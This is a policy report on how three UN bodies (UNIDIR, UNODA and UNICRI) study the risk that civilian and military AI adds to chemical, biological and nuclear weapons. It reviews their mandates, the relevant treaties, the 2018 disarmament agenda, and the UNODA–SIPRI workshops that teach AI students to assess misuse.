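# Research by UNIDIR, UNODA and UNICRI on AI and chemical, biological and nuclear risk

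## The three UN bodies and the weapons risks they study

Three United Nations bodies study how artificial intelligence (AI) may change the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is a think tank in Geneva. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) is a department of the UN Secretariat that supports governments in their disarmament talks. The United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), in Turin, researches crime and trains police, prosecutors and emergency services.

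All three bodies work by publishing, teaching, holding meetings and giving advice. None of them can inspect a company, license an AI model or bind a state. They have to persuade the governments that make binding rules, by treaty or national law, and the companies and universities that build most of the AI systems in question.

### UNIDIR, an autonomous institute

France proposed a disarmament research institute in 1978, at a special session of the UN General Assembly. According to a United Nations summary of its history, the institute opened in Geneva in 1980 as part of UNITAR, the UN's training and research institute, and the Assembly decided in 1982 to make it autonomous. The Assembly approved the institute's statute in the resolution *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (1984), by 141 votes to 1 with 3 abstentions, and the statute took effect on 1 January 1985.

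UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the United Nations, with its own trustees, who are the members of the Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters. UNIDIR's published list of trustees includes a former American arms negotiator, a Chinese diplomat, a retired Indian ambassador and the director of a Moscow research centre. The board reviews the yearly work plan and the budget. The Secretary-General appoints the director after consulting the board, and the director runs the institute under the board's general directives and reports to the General Assembly once a year. The director and the trustees therefore set the research agenda, and UNIDIR can publish a study without the agreement of member states. Donors may still have influence, since voluntary contributions made up 93 per cent of UNIDIR's funding in 2025.

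UNIDIR is small, with 77 full-time staff. Its *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) lists 132 publications and 175 events for 2025, along with two briefings to the Security Council and a five-month course on biological disarmament for 25 diplomats and scientists. One UNIDIR programme covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and another covers AI and other new technology, so a question about AI and biological weapons falls under both. A recent project, the Science and Technology Watchtower, spans the programmes and is meant to give early warning of technical developments that matter for security.

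### UNODA, a department of the Secretariat

UNODA began in 1982 as the Department for Disarmament Affairs. By its own account, it became a centre within the Department of Political Affairs in 1992, became a department again in January 1998 and took its present name in 2007. Ban Ki-moon, who proposed the 2007 reorganisation as Secretary-General, reasoned that it would involve the Secretary-General more closely in disarmament, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research and advocacy organisation in Washington.

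The office takes its instructions from resolutions. The United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) lists dozens of them, including one on AI in the military domain and one on the role of science and technology in international security. Both are listed under information and outreach, while the resolutions on biological weapons are under multilateral negotiations and most of the nuclear ones are under weapons of mass destruction. At least on paper, AI is therefore separate from biological and nuclear weapons here too. The resolution on the military domain also does not clearly cover civilian AI, meaning AI that people research, build or sell for non-military purposes, such as a chatbot sold to the public.

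UNODA's place inside the UN Secretariat affects what it can publish. Its officials staff the meetings where governments negotiate, so every side has to trust them, and the office undertakes to supply "objective, impartial" information. They would find it hard to publish criticism of one government's nuclear policy or to advocate a verification scheme that some of the parties reject. UNIDIR has more freedom in what it publishes. In 2025 it analysed how nuclear-armed states perceive nuclear risk and what a renewed arms race would mean for China, Russia and the United States, and for 2026 it planned to develop a verification mechanism for biological disarmament. The two bodies also run a yearly orientation course for diplomats together, and UNIDIR was a key implementing partner of the Secretary-General's 2018 disarmament agenda.

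UNODA's one task that resembles inspection is supporting the Secretary-General's Mechanism, under which the Secretary-General can send experts to investigate a member state's allegation that chemical or biological weapons have been used. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025) notes that experts from 16 countries trained for this work in Thailand in November 2024. The mechanism applies after an alleged attack and gives nobody a right to enter an AI company or examine a model.

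### UNICRI, a crime institute

UNICRI's background is in criminal law. In 1965, the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) called for more UN work on crime. The institute opened in Rome in 1968 as the United Nations Social Defence Research Institute. ECOSOC's *Statute of the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute* (1989) gave it a new name, new terms of reference and more permanent governance.

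Like UNIDIR, UNICRI is autonomous and has its own trustees, but its priorities come from the UN Commission on Crime Prevention and Criminal Justice, a body of member states. UNICRI's *Who We Are* lists counter-terrorism alongside corruption, cybercrime and domestic violence.

UNICRI starts from a possible offender and whether the police could stop that person and a prosecutor could prove the case, whereas disarmament researchers usually start from what governments possess and what they have promised. Its recent CBRN work reflects this approach: a July 2026 exercise for Ukraine on investigating and prosecuting CBRN crimes, practical training in special operations against radiological and nuclear trafficking, and a handbook on countering CBRN disinformation. The approach suits concerns that AI could help a small group or a single person, because the police would handle such a case. It is much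 less useful for studying a state that runs a secret weapons programme.

The three bodies may be reorganised. The United Nations' *Shifting Paradigms* (2025), part of the UN80 reform programme, sets out the Secretary-General's plan to integrate UNIDIR into UNODA and UNICRI into the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, with which UNICRI already works closely. Both institutes would keep their research independence. The United Nations' *Progress Report* (2026), from May, repeated the proposal for UNICRI. The language on UNIDIR has become milder. In the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), from July, the trustees refer to "strategic integration of efforts" with UNODA, which could mean much less than a merger. UNIDIR's director offers closer alignment but points to the autonomy in the institute's statute.

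### What the treaties prohibit

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also bans weapons and equipment for delivering them. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may keep a dangerous pathogen to make a vaccine against it. The ban applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers AI-designed toxins as well as natural ones.

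The convention is weakly enforced. It has no verification body, and no inspectors visit laboratories. Members are meant to exchange yearly declarations instead, but many never submit one. Governments negotiated a verification protocol for years, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. A small support unit within UNODA handles the convention's meetings and paperwork. A working group of members has been discussing how to strengthen the treaty, and as late as August 2026 UNIDIR held an event on how to design a body that would advise members on science and technology.

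The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they hold. As with the BWC, the ban depends on the intended purpose, because industry needs many toxic chemicals. Unlike the BWC, the CWC has inspectors, based at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, who check what states declare and visit commercial chemical plants. Inspections have not eliminated chemical weapons, and UNIDIR cites their recent use in Ukraine. It considers the chemical and biological threat the most dangerous since the cold war, and planned an initiative in 2026 to strengthen the checks on industry.

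The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is a bargain between two groups of states. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) must not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency check its nuclear material. All members undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty has no rules on how nuclear-armed states command their forces, so it does not cover a decision to put AI into an early-warning system.

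These rules bind states, so a government has to pass its own laws to bind companies and people. Security Council resolution 1540, from 2004, obliges every government to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to get these weapons. None of the three treaties requires a developer to test an AI model for dangerous knowledge before releasing it.

### How AI might bear on the weapons

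The concern about civilian AI centres on two kinds of system. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many tasks, including explaining science to people who have never studied it. The fear is that non-experts could gain knowledge that used to take years of training or a specialist's help. Biodesign tools are AI models that learn from biological data to predict or design molecules, proteins or genetic sequences. A beginner would get little from these tools, not knowing what to ask for or how to make what they proposed, but an expert might get a lot, including designs that do not occur in nature. The distinction between the two kinds of system has begun to become less clear because general-purpose models can increasingly operate specialised software for a user.

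Both are dual-use, meaning they are made for a peaceful purpose but can also serve a military or harmful one. For example, a program that predicts whether a compound is poisonous lets a drug company drop bad candidates early, but it could also help a poisoner. Banning the program would hurt patients and leaving it alone would be risky, so much of the UN work focuses more on developers' habits (UNODA's term is responsible innovation) than on prohibitions.

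The size of the risk depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other available resources alone. Suppose that 100 beginners try a harmless laboratory exercise with textbooks and a search engine, and 20 succeed. Another 100 have a chatbot as well, and 30 succeed. The uplift is 10 percentage points. A chatbot that correctly answers a hazardous question provides no uplift if the person could have found the answer just as easily in a library. The result also depends on who is tested, since a trained biologist and a school-leaver need different kinds of help.

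Laboratory work depends heavily on manual skill, which people mostly acquire by practising and watching others, so better written answers may not lead to better laboratory work. Much of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons is over how much this matters. People who think would-be attackers mainly lack knowledge will worry about each improvement in chatbots, while those who think the main obstacle is skill, materials or organisation will worry less, at least until AI systems can help with those too.

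For nuclear weapons, the main concern is what AI might do inside states that already have them, because the material for a bomb is scarce and guarded, and no chatbot can supply it. A state controls its nuclear forces through its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. In these systems, AI could sort radar and satellite data faster than people can, which might give leaders more time to think. During a crisis, it could also produce a false alarm that looks convincing to an officer who has learned to trust the machine. Uplift is not a very useful measure here, because the danger is a bad decision by people who already have the weapons.

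AI may also help detect violations. Software that finds unusual patterns could flag a disease outbreak that does not look natural, new construction at a nuclear site, or inconsistent figures in a state's declarations. Such tools are most attractive for the BWC, which has no inspectors. UNIDIR held a second event in August 2026 on technical tools for prevention and risk assessment under that treaty. An unusual pattern is a reason to ask questions, but it cannot by itself establish the purpose of a laboratory's work, which determines whether the work is legal under the BWC.

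The table lists the main programmes in which the three bodies have addressed these questions. It also mentions the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute; the United Nations Counter-Terrorism Centre (UNCCT), part of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism; and the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE).

| Programme | Body | Partner | Years | Intended audience |
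|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible innovation in the Secretary-General's disarmament agenda | UNODA | UNIDIR, among others | From 2018 | Governments, scientists, engineers, industry |
| Responsible innovation in civilian AI | UNODA | SIPRI | From 2023 | AI students, teachers, experts, companies |
| AI and biological and chemical weapons | UNIDIR | UNODA, for some BWC events | Continuing in 2026 | Diplomats, scientists, national officials |
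| AI and nuclear weapons | UNIDIR | Varies by project | Continuing in 2026 | Diplomats, defence and foreign ministries |
| RAISE | UNIDIR | Microsoft | From March 2024 | Companies, governments, researchers |
| Terrorist use of AI | UNICRI | UNCCT | From 2021 | Counter-terrorism officials, police |
| CBRN risk mitigation | UNICRI | National authorities | Continuing in 2026 | Investigators, prosecutors, emergency services |

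## Responsible innovation in the Secretary-General's 2018 disarmament agenda

Responsible innovation entered UNODA's work through a disarmament agenda that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, launched at the University of Geneva on 24 May 2018. *Securing Our Common Future* (UNODA, 2018), the agenda's text, covers first nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and then conventional arms. Another part, "Disarmament for future generations", covers technologies that could produce new weapons. Guterres issued the agenda as a non-paper, an informal, non-binding diplomatic document, and wrote in the foreword that he did not mean to "impose any specific measures" on governments.

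Earlier Secretaries-General had also promoted disarmament. The 2018 agenda's link to new technology was one of its new features, according to Bauer in *The UN Secretary-General's launch of a new disarmament agenda*, a chapter of SIPRI's 2019 yearbook.

### New science, responsible innovation and human control

Guterres grouped the concerns about new weapon technologies under law, proliferation, international stability and ethics. The proliferation concerns are the most relevant to CBRN weapons. He wrote that synthetic biology and genome editing might make prohibited weapons easier to obtain, and that 3D printing might help sensitive items spread undetected. He wanted governments to be more open about their weapons reviews, in which a state checks whether international law would allow it to use a new weapon. These reviews would rarely catch a problem with civilian AI, because a company that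 sells a chatbot or a protein-design program has no weapon to submit.

The passage on responsible innovation is about a page long and argues mainly from history. After Hiroshima, scientists and engineers looked for ways to avert the dangers their own work had helped create. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued their appeal against nuclear weapons in 1955, and the movement that followed included former members of the Manhattan Project. Scientists later warned the public about nuclear winter, developed ways to check that peaceful nuclear and chemical plants were not supplying weapons programmes, and investigated alleged attacks. Guterres saw a similar spirit in the engineers and entrepreneurs who were speaking out against AI weapons, and in companies that had promised to keep their technology for peaceful uses. He supported these efforts and wanted industry and academia to have more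 say in policy.

The precedent is a weaker model for AI companies than it appears. Inspection techniques became useful because governments had signed treaties that let inspectors in, and no treaty gives anyone comparable access to an AI developer. Guterres did not propose such a treaty, define responsible innovation, or say what a company practising it would do differently.

Guterres went into more detail on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without human intervention. He argued that older automatic weapons such as landmines behave predictably, whereas an autonomous weapon might act in ways nobody expected or could explain. A growing number of governments wanted a ban and others thought existing law was enough, but all seemed to accept some human oversight. Guterres offered to help them agree on new measures, legally binding or not. He also called for broader thinking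 about AI in "other military systems", the closest this part of the agenda comes to discussing nuclear command.

In the part on future generations, Guterres discussed AI as a component of weapons and biology as a separate concern. He did not connect AI with biological or chemical weapons there, which is understandable for 2018, years before chatbots were in general use. Later work on civilian AI and CBRN risk therefore had to start from a fairly general sentence about scientists and engineers.

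### The implementation plan

The agenda sets out actions for the Secretary-General, UNODA or UNIDIR under each theme. The actions are unnumbered in the agenda, but the implementation plan numbers them in the same order. Six of them concern science, innovation and human control.

| Action | Who acts | What the agenda promises |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Secretary-General | To "raise greater awareness on the implications raised by new weapon technologies" |
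| 25 | UNODA, with UNIDIR | To organise an informal process in which states exchange experience of weapons reviews |
| 26 | UNIDIR and partners | To support states' deliberations with "impartial and accessible studies" |
| 27 | UNIDIR | To "convene dialogue" among states, researchers, civil society and the private sector |
| 28 | Secretary-General | To "engage and work with scientists, engineers and industry to encourage responsible innovation" |
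| 29 | Secretary-General | To support new measures so that "humans remain at all times in control over the use of force" |

UNODA does much of the work on actions that name the Secretary-General as the actor. For example, as part of its work on Action 24, it prepared the *Report of the Secretary-General on current developments in science and technology* (2020), an enhanced edition of a report to the General Assembly. Action 28 has the widest scope of the six. It aims to keep the use of science and technology in general peaceful and the spread of knowledge responsible, so UNODA can apply it to university courses and commercial AI models as well as weapons.

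Governments can sign up to an action as "champions" or "supporters". UNODA added their names to the plan in February 2019, as it announced in *Implementation Plan for the SG's Disarmament Agenda updated to include Champions, Supporters* (2019). These states agree to play an active leadership role, according to *Securing our common future, An Agenda for Disarmament*, the United Nations web page that carries the plan. They can do so with money, a political commitment or just "active engagement". South Korea was still using the label in 2025, when it called itself a strong champion of youth engagement and cited Action 38 in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to a United Nations transcript.

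The plan also gives each action a status, which Bauer considered a way to monitor progress. In January 2019 the statuses ranged from "action not available yet" to implementation in development or in progress. They track officials' work on each action, so they would not show whether Action 28 had led any engineer to change a design. The UN last updated the plan's page on 5 November 2021, before the recent growth of concern about chatbots and biological weapons.

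Most governments that commented on the agenda in 2018 welcomed it. Bauer reported, however, that China was the only permanent member of the Security Council to mention it in the disarmament committee's general debate. She expected obstacles for that reason and because raising money would be difficult. She also pointed out that most of the actions on conventional arms were assigned to UN bodies but would need states' involvement to work. Action 28 has a similar problem with companies, since UNODA can invite developers to meetings but cannot require them to attend.

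### The yearly science and technology reports

Action 24 relied on reports that the General Assembly requests through its own resolutions, so the series does not depend on the agenda. World leaders also backed the reports in September 2024, when they adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on international cooperation. In Action 27(e) of the Pact, which is unrelated to Action 27 in the 2018 plan, they asked the Secretary-General to continue using these reports to update governments on "new and emerging technologies". Action 27(e) does not mention AI or any particular kind of weapon.

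UNODA is the lead office. The United Nations' *Action 27(e)*, a page that tracks progress, lists the 2025 report as completed and the next, due by 31 August 2026, as "Not started". The entry is undated, so it does not show whether UNODA missed the deadline. The milestones only require UNODA to prepare and issue a report each year, so the recorded progress does not measure whether governments use the reports.

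The United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025) is a 17-page survey of subjects from drones to quantum computing. Its AI section covers military uses, and civilian AI appears mainly in the discussions of biology and chemistry. UNODA warns that biodesign tools may help people develop biological agents that escape export controls. Large language models and other AI applications may help people find relevant information and materials, and could reduce the expertise a weapons programme needs. In chemistry, AI systems can increasingly plan and carry out laboratory work. UNODA sees a possible benefit for chemical forensics, the analysis of evidence from suspected chemical attacks, but also new difficulties in preventing chemical weapons.

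This is a clear advance on 2018, when Guterres worried about genome editing without mentioning AI. But UNODA describes what AI could do and does not estimate how likely or how large the effects would be. To show that companies have begun to assess the risk from their language models, it cites two studies from January 2024, one by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and one by RAND, an American research organisation. It does not report what either study found, which a diplomat would want to know before deciding how worried to be. Both studies were also 18 months old when the report came out in July 2025.

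UNODA's other sources on AI and biology include NTI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. UNODA works closely with UNIDIR and cites it repeatedly on military AI, drones and cloud computing, but does not cite it in the section on biology and chemistry. UNIDIR may have published less on this subject that suited a short survey.

UNODA says less about nuclear issues. It mentions that digital tools could help identify and monitor nuclear facilities, and that 3D printing can produce some nuclear-related hardware. It does not discuss AI in nuclear command, possibly because the Secretary-General submitted a separate report that year on AI in the military domain.

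UNODA recommends that states find forums to discuss how the technologies combine and build scientific reviews into the work of disarmament bodies, and that UN bodies keep involving industry and academia. It asks nothing of AI developers directly. The 2025 text is softer in one respect than its predecessor, the 2024 United Nations report. Both introductions warn, in almost the same words, that technology is outpacing governance, but the 2025 introduction omits the 2024 statement that governance frameworks "should be put into place" to minimise harm.

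### The Advisory Board's exercise for 2045

The Secretary-General also asked his Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, whose members serve as UNIDIR's trustees, to consider how science might affect peace and security by 2045, the UN's centenary. The board worked on this for two years, published first findings in an interim United Nations report in July 2024, and finished in 2025. According to the final United Nations report, fifteen members, mostly diplomats and academics, and UNIDIR's director heard from officials of the nuclear, chemical and biological treaty bodies and from outside scholars. The report names no AI company among the briefers. The members then mapped eight fields of technology and discussed the opportunities and risks in each. Their findings are informed judgements, and the board ran no experiments and gave no probabilities.

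The board's members reacted most strongly to the idea of bringing AI into nuclear command. They were "alarmed at the notion" because leaders might have less time to decide and could miscalculate in a crisis. They also worried that adversaries could corrupt the data an AI system learns from, and that officers might be unable to explain its recommendations. They considered human control of nuclear decisions essential until nuclear weapons are gone. The argument is plausible, but the board did not distinguish between uses that would pose very different dangers, such as helping to sort radar data and recommending a launch.

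On biology, the board focused most on "mirror organisms", hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules found in nature, which it thought might pose an existential risk. It listed AI and the life sciences among four "critical convergences" but did not explain how AI would add to the danger. It also discussed artificial general intelligence, a possible future AI that could surpass human intelligence and act on its own. It suggested that the UN bring scientists and companies together to explore safeguards, including ways to switch such a system off.

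The 17 recommendations reflect little of this concern, and none mentions nuclear command or biological weapons. Recommendation 8 is for states to hold structured discussions on military AI. Recommendation 4 is for national measures against malicious use, which would define a technology by its intended purpose, as the BWC and CWC already define weapons. The board considered a permanent UN body to monitor science and technology but wanted further discussion first.

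Recommendation 16 asks governments to encourage companies to join the UN Global Compact, a voluntary corporate responsibility scheme, and to adopt codes on the risks of military applications. A developer could follow such a code in full and still release a civilian model without testing whether it could help someone with biological weapons. The board also asked to return to military technology in a future programme, but its theme for 2026 and 2027 is confidence-building measures, according to the United Nations report of July 2026.

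### What the agenda changed

The clearest effect was on UNODA's outreach. Disarmament offices normally deal with diplomats, but Action 28 gave UNODA a reason to approach engineers. In Kathmandu, its regional centre for Asia and the Pacific ran two exercises, on big data and computer vision, for members of the Robotics Association of Nepal. The centre had designed them to make students and young professionals think about how a useful technology might do harm. In September 2025, UNODA took part in a session on developing robotics models responsibly, which Google DeepMind and Seoul National University hosted at a conference in Seoul, according to UNODA's *Doing Innovation Responsibly*. Both events focused on robotics and computer vision rather than biology or chemistry.

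In the United Nations programme budget for 2026, UNODA still undertakes to be "informed by" the agenda, but only in accordance with the office's mandates. UNODA can therefore cite the agenda to explain why it talks to engineers, but it gains no new power over them. The agenda also does not require companies to test models, report dangers or delay releases.

In Action 28, Guterres undertook to "engage" and "encourage" but set no target or deadline, so almost any meeting with engineers counts as implementation, and it would be hard to show that the UN had failed. Part of the reason, given in the foreword, is that he wanted to restart dialogue and leave governments with their own responsibilities. He also had little choice, since a Secretary-General cannot legislate for states or companies, and a more demanding text might have lost the support that most governments gave this one. These limits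 explain the lack of binding rules better than they explain the lack of a definition. Guterres could have described good practice, such as assessing possible misuse before publishing a model, without obliging anyone to follow it.

The loose wording of Action 28, which refers to science and technology in general, had the advantage of covering the project on the misuse of civilian AI that UNODA began with SIPRI in 2023. A more precise action written in 2018 would probably have dealt with autonomous weapons, the AI problem that governments were then discussing.

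## How UNODA and SIPRI taught AI students about misuse

In 2018, Guterres promised to encourage responsible innovation but didn't define the term. In 2022, UNODA and SIPRI began working out what it might mean for people who build civilian AI, and how to teach it to them. Vincent Boulanin, who directs SIPRI's work on AI governance, had led a study of the same subject there in 2020.

### From a South Korean grant to an EU project

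South Korea paid for the first year. According to UNODA's *It’s a wrap! A year of responsible innovation in AI for disarmament* (2022), postgraduates from around the world spent a week in online workshops, learning basic disarmament concepts and working through scenarios about how AI could help or harm disarmament. UNODA and SIPRI also wrote an article for *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineers' magazine, that described peace and security as a blind spot for the AI community. They tested teaching materials with young practitioners, then expanded the materials into a free set of factsheets, slides and animated presentations.

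The Council of the European Union approved a longer project on 18 November 2022 in *Council Decision (CFSP) 2022/2269* (2022). The final draft, *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022), provides €1,782,285.71 over 36 months, or just under €600,000 a year. UNODA was to carry out the work with SIPRI's support, and the two launched the project in early 2023.

In the preamble, the Council of the European Union justified the project by citing the EU's 2018 strategy against illicit firearms and its policy on AI, without mentioning chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also specified that it did not intend the project to establish "any new standards, principles or regulation". UNODA could therefore use the project to teach students to check a model for misuse before releasing it, but not to draft a rule requiring every developer to do so.

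### Why start with developers

UNODA calls responsible innovation an "upstream" contribution to arms control. Export controls apply when someone sends sensitive goods or technology abroad, and treaties bind companies only through national law. Developers make important choices long before these rules apply, such as what data a model learns from, what it can do and who gets a copy. The last choice can be irreversible, because once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, no later rule can recall the copies.

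The project also assumes that developers know too little about misuse. According to the project's home page, UNODA's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, earlier work with SIPRI established that people in civilian AI are "too often unaware" of the risks and unsure what to do about them. *AI risks for international peace and security*, an essay published by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, adds that the way industry talks about AI disproportionately influences how everyone else discusses the risks.

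This was probably a fair description of most robotics students in 2022. It fits the largest AI companies less well, since they now routinely take measures against misuse, as *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) acknowledges. A few of these companies control the leading general-purpose models, and a graduate student has no say in what they release. But university groups build many biodesign tools and often publish the code as a matter of course, and for CBRN risk the best argument for teaching students is that a doctoral student may be the person who puts such a tool online.

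An informed student has limited influence. A supervisor may want to publish despite the student's concerns, or another laboratory may release something similar a month later. UNODA partly addresses the first problem by teaching students when to take a concern to someone else. Its method doesn't address the second, which would require common rules.

### The definition and the method

*AI and international peace & security*, a set of UNODA teaching slides from December 2025, describes responsible innovation as an "anticipatory approach to research and innovation" that offers guidance while the effects of a new technology are still uncertain. The aim is innovation that is acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. The slides narrow this very broad aim to a procedure. The people who design a system or make decisions about it look for possible harm throughout research, development and deployment.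 These people bring in outsiders such as users, ethicists and lawmakers, and they examine a specific application because "AI" in general is too large a subject to assess.

The project focuses mainly on misuse, the deliberate use of a technology in a harmful way that its creators did not intend. The slides also cover accidents, where the intended use has bad effects, and structural risks, where AI disrupts the wider environment. Students learn to think of risk as likelihood multiplied by impact, and then to take three steps.

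The first step is to map what could go wrong. UNODA suggests several established techniques. A fault tree starts from a bad outcome and works back through the failures that would have to happen first, while an event tree starts from one event and works forward. A fishbone diagram groups possible causes by type. In the Delphi technique, experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Red-teaming means playing the attacker and looking for ways to abuse the system. The slides also prompt students to ask whether a risk comes from how they develop a system or from how they distribute it, because the remedies differ.

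The second step is to judge whether the risk is tolerable. A developer can accept it, mitigate it, avoid it by stopping development, or transfer it. UNODA considers acceptance unlikely for risks to peace and security. It uses "transfer" to mean taking the problem to someone better placed to handle it, rather than buying insurance as a business might. The developer can take the problem "horizontally" to colleagues and the research community or "vertically" to an institution, a government or lawmakers.

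The third step is to choose an intervention. A technical fix changes the system itself, for instance by limiting what it will produce, and a diffusion fix changes who can get it and in what form. The slides leave the lists of fixes blank, presumably for the class to fill in.

The second step is the hardest to apply, because UNODA sets no threshold for a tolerable risk and nobody has the numbers to multiply. Suppose that misuse of a model would injure 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 injuries a year if the annual chance of misuse is 1 in 100, but only 0.1 if the chance is 1 in 100,000. There have been too few attacks to say which figure is closer, so two careful developers could differ by a factor of a thousand and reach opposite decisions. The procedure may still be worth following, because a developer who has never considered misuse will at least notice the obvious cases.

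### An example: publishing a toxicity model

A university group might train a model to predict whether a chemical compound is poisonous, and then want to publish a paper, its code and the model.

AI students have reason to think about misuse. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes how an international security conference explored how AI for drug discovery could be misused to design biochemical weapons, and how "a thought experiment evolved into a computational proof". The proof was limited to designs on a computer and did not involve making a weapon.

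To map the risk, the group would list who might want the model and ask what each of them could do with it that they could not do already. This added ability is called uplift. Another model provides little uplift if similar ones are already public, but the risk is greater if it is far better than the others at recognising the most dangerous substances. Computer scientists may be unable to judge this, so they should ask a toxicologist from outside the group.

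Next they would judge the risk. The likelihood of misuse is probably low, since few people want to make a chemical weapon and a prediction is a small part of making one, but the impact could be severe. They would also weigh the benefits, since dropping toxic candidates early makes drug trials safer and saves money. Most groups would probably look for ways to reduce the risk rather than abandon the model or release it without precautions.

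One technical fix is to leave the most hazardous substances out of the training data. Another is to have the model return a general warning instead of a precise score. To limit the model's spread, the group could publish the paper and test results but keep the model on a university server, open to researchers who identify themselves. If the group still could not judge the danger, it could refer the question to a university review committee or to the national authority that each CWC member must designate.

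All of these options have drawbacks. Other scientists cannot fully check a result without the model, and running a server takes money and staff for years. Researchers at less well-known institutions may struggle to get access. The method makes the group consider such drawbacks but includes no guidance on how to weigh them.

*Toward a framework for risk mitigation of potential misuse of artificial intelligence* is another proposal, which deals with biomedical research and uses drug and chemical discovery as one of its test cases. In its framework, researchers start with existing ethical frameworks and regulatory measures, then try off-the-shelf AI solutions, and then build safeguards into their own design. If the risks still outweigh the benefits, they should consider a different approach or research question. UNODA also includes stopping as an option, but the biomedical framework is more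 helpful to a student deciding what to try first.

### The student workshops

UNODA and SIPRI taught the method in two-day workshops for master's and doctoral students. The dates and numbers come from UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025), a running record of the project's events.

| Dates | City | Local partner | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
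| 16–17 November 2023 | Malmö | Malmö and Umeå universities | 24 | 17 |
| 14–15 February 2024 | Tallinn | Tallinn University of Technology | 18 | 13 |
| 6–7 June 2024 | Lisbon | Instituto Superior Técnico | 18 | 11 |
| 20–21 November 2024 | Brussels | VUB AI Experience Centre | – | – |

The first three workshops had 60 participants in total. The record includes a call for applicants for the Brussels workshop but no report of the event. The series was to have four workshops, but Boulanin and colleagues count five for graduate students. They may be including a May 2025 meeting in New York, which students also attended.

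In Tallinn and Lisbon, students took part in red-teaming and blue-teaming exercises, in which a red team looks for ways to misuse a peaceful system and a blue team tries to prevent that misuse. The Tallinn exercises used scenarios, though UNODA does not describe them. Students also did their own risk assessments and challenged one another's ideas. This seems a sensible way to teach the subject, because engineers normally design for users who want the product to work as advertised, and many have probably never had to consider users who want to misuse it.

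The groups were unusually international. Participants in Tallinn came from countries including China, Iran, Estonia and Lithuania, a mix that a single government would struggle to bring together for a course. UNODA and SIPRI covered travel and accommodation for those who needed it, and successful participants received a UN certificate. Applicants needed no background in ethics or security, but the organisers selected them partly for motivation, so those who got in were probably more interested in the subject than most of their classmates.

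The recruitment had two gaps relevant to CBRN risk. The Brussels call was open to students at universities in Europe, Africa, Asia, Oceania, the Middle East, and Central and South America. It left out the United States, where companies build most of the leading general-purpose models, although the Malmö group had included at least one participant from there. The call invited students of "AI, robotics and related disciplines" and listed computer science, data science and mechanical engineering as examples. It did not mention computational biology or chemistry, the fields most likely to produce biodesign tools.

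The project's advisory board had a similar slant. Three of its six members worked in robotics, and none of the biographies on the home page mentions research in biology or chemistry. The board was therefore less well placed to advise on pathogens than on drones, a common example of civilian technology that armies have adopted.

### Working with teachers

Workshops of about 20 people can reach few AI students, so UNODA and SIPRI also tried to persuade lecturers to teach the subject themselves. They held four roundtables with science and engineering faculty. One took place in Lisbon on 5 June 2024, the day before the student workshop and immediately after a conference on trustworthy AI. The participants discussed how to fit peace and security into AI education. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not say who said it.

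The largest effort was in New York. On 7 May 2025, researchers and diplomats toured a robotics centre at New York University (NYU) and held a panel discussion on misuse. A workshop followed on 8 and 9 May, at NYU's engineering school and UN headquarters. AI researchers, teachers and students spent the first day discussing how to cover dual-use risks in science and engineering courses, and compared how they already taught AI. On the second day they met officials, including Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, and Maritza Chan Valverde, who chaired the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

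In July 2025, UNODA, SIPRI and Vivianne Manlai of the Talos Network spoke to more than 200 people at the AI for Good summit in Geneva. The speakers argued that change had to start with the education of AI practitioners.

Two of the host universities already had links to the project through members of its advisory board. Frank Dignum is a professor at Umeå, and Julia Stoyanovich and Ludovic Righetti teach at NYU. These links probably made the events easier to arrange. Arranging them would be harder in a department with a crowded timetable and no staff who know about arms control. Ready-made slides would be most useful there, but only if someone in the department looked for them.

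### The handbook

Boulanin, Ovink and Palayer (2025) turned the teaching into a book, the *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security*, which UNODA published on 31 July 2025 as number 45 in its Occasional Papers series. The handbook is meant to give AI practitioners the "basic knowledge and means" to understand, evaluate and reduce the risk that "irresponsible actors" will misuse civilian AI. It is written for individual readers and for teachers who want course material.

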